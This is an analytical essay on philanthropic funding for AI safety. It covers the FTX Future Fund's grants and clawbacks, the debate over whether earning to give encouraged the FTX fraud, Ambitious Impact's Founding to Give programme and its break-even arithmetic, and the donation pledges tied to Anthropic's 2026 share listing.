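An early Alameda employee disputed the popular story that the firm first grew rich by buying bitcoin in America and selling it in Asia, where the price was higher. In a comment on the fund staff's resignation statement (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*), the employee recalled that Alameda never got around South Korea's capital controls. It made perhaps $10 million to $30 million on the Japanese version of the trade, by this account, then lost nearly all of it through bad bets and mismanagement. Another commenter speculated that $50 million from Jaan Tallinn did more to launch Bankman-Fried's career than the trade did. If that is right, a donor the movement had already won over helped create its most famous earner.

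In early 2018 a group of senior staff tried to buy Bankman-Fried out. He refused, and they left. They described him as reckless and uninterested in management, and at least one thought he had no respect for legal safeguards.

These warnings seemed less convincing once FTX succeeded. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) recalls that the people who left Alameda had expected it to fail, and that several later decided they had been wrong. Some advised Bankman-Fried's fund, took its grants or traded on his exchange. In November 2021, one person who still had doubts put the yearly chance of FTX customers losing money at 10%, thinking mainly of hackers, but lowered it to 5% the following March. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put it at 1.3%. A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that former critics had good reason to come back, because Bankman-Fried had the money. Their return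 was therefore weak evidence that he had changed.

### What the Future Fund promised, awarded and paid

Bankman-Fried's fortune peaked at more than $22 billion, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). Most of it was the paper value of his stake in his own companies. The sums get much smaller at each later step.

| Stage | Amount | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Peak paper wealth | over $22B | None yet |
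| Planned for the fund's first year | $100M to $1B | All |
| Awarded by June 2022 | $132M | All |
| Awarded by 1 September 2022 | $160M | All |
| Awarded to AI safety by August 2022 | about $32M | AI safety |
| Paid | no full record | — |
| Repaid by Effective Ventures, the largest known case | $26.8M | All |

The $160 million is the best figure for awards because it is the latest the fund itself gave. It also falls within an EA Forum commenter's estimate of $150 million to $200 million. The Forum's topic page, *Future Fund*, gives only about $100 million.

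In June 2022 the fund counted 76 grants and investments in AI, worth $20 million, or 15% of its total. It had awarded more to biosecurity ($30 million) and to building the effective altruism movement ($34 million). A later count from its public database put the AI safety total at about $32 million by August. The biggest AI grant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant.

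*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites a much larger New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic shares. The remaining $30 million or so for AI safety is close to the database count, and is roughly 0.15% of Bankman-Fried's peak fortune.

Nobody has published a full record of how much of this reached the recipients. The fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a statistics website, whose trustees turned it down after their own checks. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, received the first part of a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, which then paused the remaining payments.

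Some recipients also had to give money back. American law lets a bankrupt company's administrators reclaim certain payments it made before the bankruptcy, including some gifts, to share among everyone it owes. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, paid back $26,786,503. According to *EV updates*, this was everything its British and American branches had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Part of the repayment was FTX's own money and the rest came from donors who had agreed to that use, so the charity didn't have to spend new donations on the settlement. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, returned money voluntarily.

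Many recipients of smaller grants may have kept the money. By June 2022 the fund had made 119 awards of less than $50,000, averaging about $17,000. One commenter put the rate of the administrators' senior lawyers at $2,000 an hour. At that rate, a day's work would cost about as much as recovering an average award would bring in.

### The worry about easy money

While the fund was open, many people in the movement worried that it had too much money. The fund's open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund also gave over 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them propose grants, which it usually reviewed within 72 hours. Of the 76 AI awards, 60 came through them.

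In April 2022 a forum user called CitizenTen warned that the money was attracting people who only pretended to share the movement's goals. The post, "The Vultures Are Circling", described online groups that swapped tips for gaming the application process, and a programme that offered young people $50,000 with no conditions. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes it and several similar posts from that spring. In one of them, Ben Kuhn argued that grift was a bigger danger than looking extravagant.

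The evidence that people pretended to care about AI to get grants was mostly anecdotal. The fund accepted only about 4% of the applications to its open call, so pretending can't have worked very often there. It is harder to judge the grants that individuals proposed, because the fund kept most of those individuals' names private. This protected them from flattery but made it hard for outsiders to see which of them were funding their friends.

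Abundant money may have done more harm by discouraging criticism. One commenter who had spoken to Bankman-Fried admitted being reluctant to insult him even after the crash, in case he became powerful again. Someone hoping for a salary from his fund would have had a stronger reason to keep quiet. Some of the largest grants also went to organisations with close ties to the fund. Longview Philanthropy, which received $15 million, listed both MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as advisers on its website.

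### The forecast of more billionaires

In mid-2022, a young blogger predicted that the number of effective altruist billionaires would grow significantly. He argued that giving offers very ambitious people a purpose they can't find in ordinary business, and that the movement brings together potential founders who are willing to take risks. He also thought employees would work harder for a boss who planned to give the profits away. His main example was FTX, where, as he understood it, the average employee worked ten hours a day, six days a week.

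He bet another blogger $250, at even odds, that there would be ten new effective altruist billionaires within five years. A commenter then offered him 4-to-1 odds on stricter terms. The ten would have to appear on Bloomberg's or Forbes' list and each give more than $50 million to effective altruist causes in 2027. The terms excluded people who were already giving on a large scale and anyone whose money came from FTX, Alameda or Moskovitz.

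At those odds, the blogger would come out ahead on average if he had a better than 20% chance of being right. He accepted but forgot to follow up, and months later he suggested staking $10 against $40. The commenter declined because the sum was too small to bother with and there was little evidence that the blogger would pay a larger one.

Nobody can settle the question until the end of 2027. Anthropic is now the most likely source of ten such donors, and its founders' wealth doesn't depend on holding customers' savings. But FTX failed within months of the essay, which had said Bankman-Fried's sincerity was beyond question. Another reader had replied that the average billionaire becomes one in their sixties, which is a reason to put more effort into persuading older people and less into waiting for young founders.

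### Who lost money, and who got it back

FTX's leaders took customers' deposits to cover losses at Alameda, although the exchange's terms forbade it. Within days of the collapse, MacAskill posted *A personal statement on FTX*, and he already thought this was more likely than not. He later said that over a million people lost money.

The administrators first expected to repay only part of what FTX owed. But they then found missing assets, and cryptocurrency prices recovered. In March 2024 they also sold Anthropic shares worth more than $880 million, according to Fortune (2025). The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. The sale covered about two-thirds of FTX's stake, and the administrators sold the rest within a few months for about $450 million. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's creditors, most of them customers, so AI safety groups gained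 nothing from Bankman-Fried's most valuable AI investment.

Even customers who have been repaid may have lost out, because the administrators value each claim at the prices of 11 November 2022. If a customer's coins were worth $1,000 on that day and $4,000 when her repayment arrived, her claim is only for $1,000. Customers are still pursuing other companies for compensation. Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026) reports that the law firm agreed to the payment in May 2026.

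The collapse also disrupted people who had planned around the grants. At least 20 researchers at top universities had awards of more than $100,000 each, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Korbinian Kettnaker had to drop out of his PhD at Cambridge when his funding fell through, and some researchers tried to repay money they had already received (PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* (2023)). Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help affected individuals change their career plans, and made separate grants to organisations.

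Other funders had also expected Bankman-Fried to keep giving. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that the field lost several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding. Organisations had hired and planned as though this money would arrive. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to AI safety researchers, had a shortfall of $450,000 a month, partly because of a separate change in its relationship with Open Philanthropy.

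The damage to the movement's reputation is harder to quantify. MacAskill thinks the scandal made it much harder for thousands of honest people to do good, and led many to distance themselves from effective altruism. Effective Ventures commissioned an investigation by a law firm, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Effective Ventures then decided to split its projects into independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years. Both efforts took staff time that could have gone to the movement's actual work.

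The measure used for the other cases leaves out the losses of FTX's customers, so it makes the 2012 lunch look like a bargain. The lunch cost almost nothing, and $32 million for AI safety after ten years is worth about $12 million at a discount rate of 10%. But some of the money behind the grants belonged to the customers, and they lost hundreds of times more than AI safety groups received.

### Did earning to give encourage the fraud?

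Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of earning to give. After the collapse, Moskovitz wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged his unethical behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that "Either is bad."

The idea could plausibly have this effect, because a donor who cares equally about every extra dollar should accept gambles that would frighten an ordinary owner, as Shulman argued for start-ups. Bankman-Fried seems to have taken this attitude further than most. A former colleague recalled him saying that he had bet the whole company on FTX while giving it less than a 20% chance of paying off. Such a bet may be defensible if he is risking only his own money, but an exchange also holds the savings of customers who never agreed to the gamble.

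Shared ideals may also have made people less careful. Kerry Vaughan, a critic of the movement with friends at Alameda, wrote that Alameda's early staff let Bankman-Fried register the firm in his name alone because they trusted each other as effective altruists. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, recommended judging how "aligned" people were before giving them a lot of power. She, Bankman-Fried, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh committed the fraud. Some people had doubts about Bankman-Fried, but MacAskill had heard none about the other three. The involvement of several idealistic colleagues is probably the best evidence against blaming the fraud on one man's character.

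A commenter on MacAskill's post went further and argued that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds ever, while founding less than 0.1% of the world's start-ups. That gap comes almost entirely from one company, because frauds of that size are so rare that a single case can be a large percentage of them.

One argument against blaming earning to give is that Kaufman, West and many others who tried it donated for years without stealing from anyone. A journalist who had written enthusiastically about Bankman-Fried's giving was devastated by the news, but concluded in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) that earning to give wasn't the problem. The early Alameda employee who had clashed with him most didn't blame the movement. She thought he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, though she warned readers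 not to put much weight on this.

Effective Ventures' investigators found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew about the fraud. The finding is useful but limited, because the charity commissioned the investigation and hasn't published the full report. Even if nobody at the charity knew, the movement's ideas may still have played a part in the fraud.

MacAskill points out that long before the collapse, he and other leaders had warned against using good ends to justify harmful means. But part of their argument was that a scandal would do more damage in the long run, which someone confident he won't get caught can easily dismiss.

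How much one case should change anyone's mind about earning to give depends on how common fraud is among similar founders. Someone might start out 20% confident that earning to give raises a founder's risk of committing a major fraud by four percentage points. If the usual risk is 1%, earning to give would make fraud five times as likely, so seeing one case should raise their confidence to about 56%. If the usual risk is 10%, it would make fraud only 1.4 times as likely, and their confidence should rise to 26%.

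Cryptocurrency exchanges in 2022 were probably closer to the higher figure. They were lightly regulated, and MacAskill now thinks fraud is surprisingly common even in ordinary business. Ben Delo, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur who supported effective altruist causes, pleaded guilty in 2022 to failing to maintain proper checks against money laundering at his exchange. Vaughan says MacAskill courted him as a donor, so the movement could also have come to depend on a lawbreaker by persuading people who were already rich.

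The fraud therefore has very little bearing on a maths student who joins an established trading firm and donates half her salary. It is more relevant to encouraging young founders to seek enormous fortunes in industries with weak rules, especially when their friends admire them too much to check on them. FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. MacAskill thinks knowing this would have helped people much more than pooling their opinions of Bankman-Fried's character.

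## Founding to Give: a programme that trained founders who promised half their proceeds

Sixteen months after FTX went bankrupt, the charity incubator Ambitious Impact (AIM), previously called Charity Entrepreneurship, began recruiting people who wanted to build companies and give away much of the money they made. Until then, AIM had started only nonprofits. Its staff look for cheap ways to help people or animals, then find founders and match them into teams. The new programme, Founding to Give, recruited and matched founders in the same way, but to start ordinary companies. AIM ran it twice, in early 2025 and early 2026, and announced in June 2026 that it wouldn't run another round.

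### The case for it in 2024

Baas, Speziali and colleagues (2024), in *AIM (CE) new program*, argued that good charities were short of money and relied on too few donors. They added that AIM's usual work was limited because philanthropists can fund only so many new charities a year, while companies can raise money from commercial investors. They wrote mostly about global health charities and didn't mention AI safety.

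AIM used a model to predict that the average founder would donate $1 million a year, and the median founder $130,000. It assumed that graduates had a 40% chance of getting into Y Combinator, compared with about 2% for applicants in general. Kyle Smith, an admirer of AIM's charity work, called this "WILDLY optimistic" in a comment and suggested trying 5% or 10%. If all the predicted donations came from companies that got into Y Combinator, a 10% chance would cut the average to $250,000.

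Federico Speziali of AIM conceded that 40% might be a bit optimistic. But he pointed out that AIM usually accepts only about 1% of applicants, could choose people with Y Combinator in mind, and could send the rest to other incubators.

The median is hard to believe too. AIM originally asked founders for half of their personal proceeds above $1 million. In Shulman's start-up data, two-thirds of venture-backed founding teams made less than $1 million, so a typical founder would owe nothing unless the model included other income or later companies.

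Smith also doubted that creating entrepreneurs who share the movement's values was better than persuading successful ones to adopt them. Speziali replied that persuasion is harder than people expect. He said Founders Pledge had found it difficult to change what its members cared about, and only about a quarter of their donations went to charities that AIM would call effective. He expected people who already had the right values to promise more and choose better charities. In 2025, however, 54% of what Founders Pledge's members gave went to its recommendations, so his comparison now looks less favourable to AIM, although the two organisations may disagree about which charities are effective.

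### Twelve weeks and a promise

Applicants didn't need a team or an idea. The listing for the second cohort, *Founding to Give program*, describes four selection stages: a form, a short recorded interview, a test task and a final interview. AIM wanted software engineers, former founders and people who knew an industry well, and it told applicants to aim for large exits.

The founders spent the first month together, testing ideas and looking for a co-founder. They then spent two months working remotely on a product, looking for early customers and preparing to approach investors or larger incubators. AIM paid for flights and housing in the first month. It also gave the first cohort £1,900 a month for up to four months, according to *Applications Now Open for AIM’s 2025 Programs* (Williamson, Stoks and Baas, 2024). For the second cohort, AIM worked with the School for Moral Ambition and changed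 the pledge to 5% of proceeds under $1 million and 50% of anything above that, according to Ambitious Impact's *Startup Founder* advertisement.

AIM took no shares and asked for no board seats. This made the programme attractive to founders who wanted to keep control, but it left AIM with no formal way to restrain a founder who behaved like Bankman-Fried.

It is unclear whether AIM could have enforced the pledge. AIM's recruitment pages call it a pledge or a commitment and don't mention a contract, but EA Funds' *Founders Pledge General Fund* describes Founders Pledge members' promise as legally binding. If the founders AIM trained signed nothing enforceable, their giving depends on what they still believe in five or ten years, and on whether they would be embarrassed to break the pledge in front of the other founders.

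### What the founders say they would have done anyway

Baas and T.K. (2026) report in *AIM's Founding to Give Program* that the two rounds drew over 3,000 applications. AIM chose 38 founders, who started 24 companies. Several founders later got into well-known incubators, including Y Combinator, but Baas and T.K. don't say how many. If AIM's 40% had been right, about ten of the 24 companies would eventually get in, compared with one or two at Smith's rates.

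Baas and T.K. reported no exits, which is unsurprising because the first cohort had finished only 15 months earlier. One reader expected to know within two to five years whether the programme had worked. When it launched, another reader had proposed judging it by whether any company from the first cohort would lead to more than $1 million in donations by the end of 2036.

A commenter on the update asked why the programme should get credit for any of this, since someone who wants to start a company and give away the proceeds will probably do it anyway, and someone who doesn't want to give has little reason to join. Baas answered with AIM's internal surveys. Before the programme, the median founder put their chance of founding something within three years without it at 65% to 75%. But founders said they would otherwise have donated only about 10% of their proceeds.

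Many of the founders told AIM that nobody had asked them to give so much before. Others realised that they weren't starting a company for the money. Some had joined for the training and the chance to meet a co-founder, and accepted the pledge as a condition of joining. Nearly everyone in the second cohort called the pledge a reason to join, because they expected it to attract people who shared their values. Only one person considered it a slight drawback.

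These answers suggest that the programme did more to persuade founders to give than to create new founders. Suppose a founder had a 70% chance of starting a company without the programme and would have donated 10% of the proceeds. The table shows her expected donation as a share of what the company would earn her, assuming it does equally well in every case.

| What the programme changes | Expected donation |
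|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Only whether she starts a company | 10% |
| Only how much she gives | 35% |
| Both | 50% |

Persuading her to give half adds 28 percentage points, while making sure she starts the company adds only three. Most of Founding to Give's value probably came from asking for a large promise from people who were about to become founders and wanted something from AIM, even though the programme looked like a way to create new earners.

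The answers are self-reported, though, so they have the same weakness as Giving What We Can's survey of its pledgers. If the founders would actually have given 30% without the programme, it raised their giving by 20 percentage points instead of 40.

### How much the founders need to make

Baas estimates that each cohort cost about £260,000 in direct costs, mostly staff and stipends. That makes £520,000 for both, or under £14,000 per founder. If giving rises by 40 percentage points, the founders' proceeds must reach

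$$\frac{£520{,}000}{0.50 - 0.10} = £1.3\text{ million}$$

At $1.35 to the pound, this is about $1.75 million. One modest sale would be enough, and Baas likewise says it would take only one successful company.

The real figure is higher. One reason is the pledge itself, because founders promised half only of what they make above $1 million. If one founder makes $X$ million dollars, where $X$ is more than 1, the extra donation under the second cohort's terms is

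$$0.05 + 0.5(X - 1) - 0.1X = 0.4X - 0.45$$

The first term is the 5% she owes on her first million, and the last term is what she would have given anyway. She now has to make about $2.9 million to cover the cost. If she makes less than about $1.1 million, she owes less under the pledge than the 10% she says she would have given without it.

The donations a founder would have made from a salary also matter. If 30% of the 38 founders wouldn't otherwise have started a company, about 11 people gave up a salary to do so. If each would have donated $10,000 a year for three years, charities lose roughly $300,000. The table applies this correction and three others, which assume that the money takes eight years to arrive, that a quarter of founders break the pledge and give only what they would have given anyway, and that a fifth of the extra money goes to AI safety. These numbers are guesses. Each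 row includes the corrections above it.

| Correction | Extra donations needed | Proceeds needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7M | $1.75M |
| First $1M mostly exempt | $0.7M | $2.9M |
| Lost donations from salaries | $1.0M | $3.6M |
| Eight-year delay at 10% a year | $2.1M | $6.5M |
| A quarter of pledges broken | $2.9M | $8.3M |
| Only a fifth goes to AI safety | $14.3M | $37M |

The last correction matters most. AIM let founders choose their own charities and never steered the programme towards AI safety, so even a fifth may be too high. At 1%, roughly the share at Founders Pledge, the founders would need to make more than $700 million.

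If a company wouldn't have existed without AIM, though, the whole donation is new, including the first 10%. If the chance of this is 30%, giving rises by an average of 43 percentage points instead of 40, and the simple sum falls from $1.75 million to about $1.6 million.

Start-up data gives some idea of whether the founders will make enough. Suppose a tenth of the 24 companies raise venture capital and their founding teams make the average in Shulman's table, $9.2 million. Their expected total would be about $22 million. That would comfortably repay the programme's costs if donations to every cause count, but not if only AI safety counts. Much also depends on luck, which the average doesn't show. With two or three venture-backed companies, the chance that any team makes more than $10 million is less than one in three.

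Breaking even is also a low standard for a fundraising programme. To match Giving What We Can's multiplier of 7 across all causes, the founders would have to make about $51 million.

### Why AIM stopped

AIM closed the programme although Baas and T.K. thought it had found several promising approaches. They thought each approach needed its own programme, with talent and connections that AIM lacked, and AIM preferred to concentrate on nonprofits. It had helped start about 50 nonprofits since 2018, according to Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026). Its next round starts in February 2027 and is only for animal charities.

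The programme had also acquired a second aim that didn't fit well with the first. T.K. and Baas argued in *Can for-profit companies create significant, direct impact?* (2025) that some companies do a lot of good through what they sell, without needing donations. One example was Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone. AIM estimated that it might save about 10,000 lives a year at scale. The usual objection is that another company would have met the same demand. T.K. and Baas replied that markets often miss opportunities, especially in poorer countries, and that saving lives a few years sooner is valuable even if another company would eventually have done the same.

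But a founder looking for the biggest exit will often choose a different company from one looking for the most useful product. By 2026 Baas and T.K. favoured separate incubators for companies that do good directly. Each would focus on a single field, such as healthcare in India, so that its investors, advisers and potential co-founders all knew the same industry. Ideas that could cover their costs but never grow very large would go through AIM's charity programme, where they would have to be as cost-effective as the charities.

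For people who mainly want to donate, Baas and T.K. recommended a much bigger programme than AIM had tried. It would support hundreds of companies a year, probably from San Francisco, and focus on founders well suited to building companies at the frontier of AI. They thought AI had made the results of ordinary software start-ups even more uneven and harder to predict.

Scale would help because a few companies produce most of the money. If a tenth of the companies raise venture capital, and 1.9% of those earn their founders over $100 million, as in Shulman's data, a group of 24 has less than a 5% chance of producing such a success, while a group of 300 has about a 43% chance. At AIM's cost of roughly £22,000 per company, 300 would cost £6.5 million a year, and San Francisco would probably be more expensive. The larger programme would have the same expected return per pound but would be less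 likely to end with nothing.

It might be hard to fill that many places with good people. Baas and T.K. warn that the founders best suited to this path often have other valuable options. Such a founder might otherwise work on AI safety directly. A company at the frontier could also speed up AI development, which would offset some of the good done by the eventual gift. AIM's terms did not account for this harm, although AIM said in its 2024 announcement that it favoured companies with good side effects.

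### Surplus and other successors

Austin (2026) announced an incubator for software companies in *Surplus*, less than two weeks before AIM's update. Manifund runs it with Mox, which provides office space in San Francisco. Austin found AIM's advice to other incubators useful and hoped to improve on AIM's programme by offering seed money and working in a narrower field.

The first batch was due to run from 27 July to 16 October 2026, with about ten founders. Surplus had raised $1.5 million for it by the time of Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, and ten investments of $100,000 would use two-thirds of that. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Austin says he wants AI tools that help people reason and work together, websites that explain ideas to the public, and infrastructure for the movement, such as a better way to make grants. Surplus is therefore closer to AIM's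 second aim, companies that do good through their products, than to founding to give.

akrolsmir's *Surplus, an Incubator for Public Good* lists the terms as $100,000 at a $2 million cap, which amounts to a stake of about 5%. AIM's pledge could be worth much more. If two founders owned 35% of a company between them and sold it for $50 million, they would owe charities about $7.9 million under the second cohort's terms. A 5% stake would bring in at most $2.5 million, and less if later investors had diluted it. But shareholders have a legal right to their money. If the founders in this example paid less than about a third of what they promised, the stake would bring in more.

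AIM is still looking for someone to run a version of Founding to Give, and has published its research and a tool that compares founding a company with donating from a salary. In the meantime, High Impact Professionals offers some structured support through an accelerator with a track for entrepreneurs. AIM's proposal for hundreds of companies a year remains untested, and the 38 founders from the first two cohorts are still trying to build companies they can sell.

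## Anthropic: founders and staff who held the ideas before they had the money

Ambitious Impact asked its founders to promise donations before they had companies worth selling. At least one founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had made such a promise more than ten years before the company existed. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At that price, its seven founders' current pledge is worth $112 billion, more than twice what Benjamin Todd thought donors had committed to the whole effective altruism movement in 2021.

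### From a student's pledge to a listed company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can. He signed in 2010, while still a student, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). That year he publicly explained why he had given $10,000 to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines, as Infobae recounts. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, knew him when both were doctoral students. Kaplan told an audience in 2025 that they once spent a car ride discussing how to investigate which charities do the most good, and joked about how much "largesse" they had to hand out.

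| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Dario Amodei pledges a tenth of his income |
| 2019 | Ben Mann, later on Anthropic's founding team, publishes "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist" |
| 2021 | Anthropic starts; Jaan Tallinn leads its first investment round and Dustin Moskovitz invests |
| February 2026 | Investors value it at $380 billion; staff may sell up to $6 billion of shares |
| October 2026 | Anthropic announces a Public Benefit Fund and publishes its listing documents |
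| 19 November 2026 | Shares begin trading, after a listing price of $83 |

Transformer counts Mann as a co-founder, but he isn't one of the seven in the listing documents. Two of the seven, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed the 10% pledge. So have Amanda Askell, who wrote the principles that guide Claude's behaviour, and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The Wall Street Journal found that at least 50 current and former employees had signed. The Financial Times found more than 60, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

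Anthropic's founders set out to build advanced AI and make it safe, and many of the first employees thought this was the most important work they could do. The fortunes that followed were a side effect, not the purpose of the company. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have since distanced themselves from effective altruism, but their personal ties to it are still close. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, advised Moskovitz and Cari Tuna for years and now works at Anthropic.

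Anthropic's early investors included Moskovitz and Tuna, donors whom the movement had already won over, and FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, it had helped to turn into a donor. FTX's stake went to repay its creditors. Moskovitz and Tuna moved theirs into a nonprofit they haven't named so that they wouldn't personally profit from the investment, a spokesperson told The New York Times.

Earlier chapters treated persuasion and wealth creation as separate efforts, but at Anthropic the persuasion came first and cost very little. At the listing price, the average founder's pledge is worth about $16 billion. If Amodei's is about average, and joining Giving What We Can in 2010 caused 1% of it, that 1% would be $160 million, or about $32 million when discounted at 10% a year from 2027 to 2010. That is about twice the $16 million in value that Giving What We Can estimates all its work in 2025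 produced. The 1% is a guess, though. Amodei was already thinking hard about charity when he signed, and nobody in 2010 could have known which student to persuade.

### The four pools of money

Anthropic's giving comes in four parts, and newspapers often add some of them together.

| Pool | Value at $83 a share | Legal status | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% | $112B | Voluntary and revocable | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
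| Employees' pledged shares | about $20B | Promised under a company programme; final once in a charitable account | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Company match | about $46B | Terms set out in plan documents filed with the listing | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Shares held by a company that Anthropic owns | No timetable |

The founders' promise is the largest and the least secure. Anthropic describes the pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders could give to working charities, or put the shares into private foundations and decide later. Transformer valued the same pledge at about $38 billion in February, and it has since tripled because the company became more valuable.

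The employee programme is more generous than most company matching schemes. Anthropic adds three of its own shares for each share that a longer-serving employee donates, so a $1 million gift of stock becomes $4 million for charity. Newer employees get a one-for-one match. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion at roughly $95 a share and would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. If every pledge qualifies for one of those two rates, about $15 billion of the $23 billion must come from employees with the three-for-one match.

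About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or roughly 2,650 people, take part in the donation match. That is more than 40 times as many as the newspapers found among Giving What We Can's signers. The newspapers' counts probably missed some people, but the gap is so wide that the match must have drawn in many employees who had never promised to give. An offer to quadruple someone's donation is strongly persuasive, and few fundraising charities could afford to make it.

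Other shareholders bear part of the cost, because the company issues new stock for the match. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the accounts shown to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for charity.

Anthropic itself controls the fund and gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board can choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, which would put the first threshold near $124.50 a share. The extra 2% would then be worth about $42 billion.

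Anthropic set the fund up as a limited liability company rather than a charitable foundation. American foundations must give away a minimum share of their assets each year and make their tax filings public. The fund doesn't have to do either, so "transparency is voluntary", as Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express. Anthropic has promised to report on what the fund does. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

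Anthropic says the pledges, the match and the fund together cover roughly 20% of its shares, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The estimates in the table add up to about 18%, so TechCrunch may have undercounted what employees have pledged.

All four pools rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. They then reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Over those eight days the combined value of the pools rose from about $220 billion to about $365 billion, an increase of nearly 80 times what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

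### What had been paid by December 2026

Most of this money hasn't been paid out yet. Anthropic has made smaller commitments outside the four pools and has paid out only some of that money.

| Recipient or purpose | Promised | Known to have been paid |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area nonprofits, through an account at the San Francisco Foundation | $50M | $0.5M |
| Research and action on AI's effects on jobs | $200M | no figure |
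| Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits | $150M | no figure |
| Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | — | $40M |

The first $500,000 for the Bay Area went to a food bank, two organisations that help homeless people, and a firefighters' toy programme. The only entry that might count as AI safety funding is the $40 million for Public First Action, which Canelakes classes as policy spending, not charity. Anyone who includes advocacy in AI safety funding would count at least part of it, but the money came from the company, not its newly rich staff.

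Employees may have given more in private. The share sale in February let them raise cash before the listing, and some could have donated it straight away. But buyers reportedly had trouble finding willing sellers, because many staff expected the company's value to rise. Anthropic also works with providers of donor-advised funds, including Daffy, whose chief executive says people in AI "are giving now". It is unclear how much employee stock these accounts already hold.

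Most holders of Anthropic shares can't sell them for up to 180 days after the listing, until about mid-May 2027, under an agreement called a lock-up. The lock-up could end sooner, once the company reports its first-quarter results. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares until it ends. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though some of their shares are released at around the same time as the staff's.

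A charity could easily wait longer than that. An employee who puts $10 million of stock into a donor-advised fund next June gets her tax deduction immediately, but the law doesn't require the account to pay out anything in a given year. Newspapers will probably report the $10 million as donated, even if no research group receives any of it until 2030.

### Who is advising the new donors

Charities have known for months that this money might come, and they know others are asking for it too. Some employees have invited charity representatives to Anthropic's San Francisco offices to help them plan their giving, according to Takvim. A meeting like that takes a charity very little time compared with the years it might take to get to know a retired billionaire.

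Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees. He thinks his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more. He told the Associated Press that anyone about to become very rich will have strangers "knocking down their door", so his group has tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful".

Several organizations want to advise these donors. Coefficient Giving's single-cause funds would suit an engineer who has no time to study every charity. Longview Philanthropy already expects Anthropic's staff to be among its next major donors. The Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services for donors interested in AI safety.

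They already belong to the same social circles as the people they hope to advise. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's main AI lab combined, according to Transformer. Three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, so some may have come to hire people rather than choose charities.

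Other groups are getting ready to spend more. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, so families need a phone to take part. This year it raised investment for a supply chain that can provide many more phones, at about $15 each. Its president, Nick Allardice, says he is cautiously optimistic but doesn't know what will happen. If AI safety groups have done less to prepare, donors may find it easier to give large sums to a charity like his.

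Some of the attention is political. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a line from Amodei's 2010 blog post on giving, which judged an adult's death perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Budowich presented it as one of the "insane beliefs" behind Anthropic's approach to charity. Health economists routinely make such comparisons, but a charity that takes Anthropic money might have to defend a donor's old blog posts. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving has urged organisations to expect closer press scrutiny and to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrives.

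### How much will go to AI safety

Alexander Berger expects the next AI donors to defer to groups like Coefficient for well under half of their giving, and he doesn't expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". He has a reason to play down Coefficient's role in public, since it would attract even more criticism if it looked set to control the new money. But his prediction fits what the donors have said so far.

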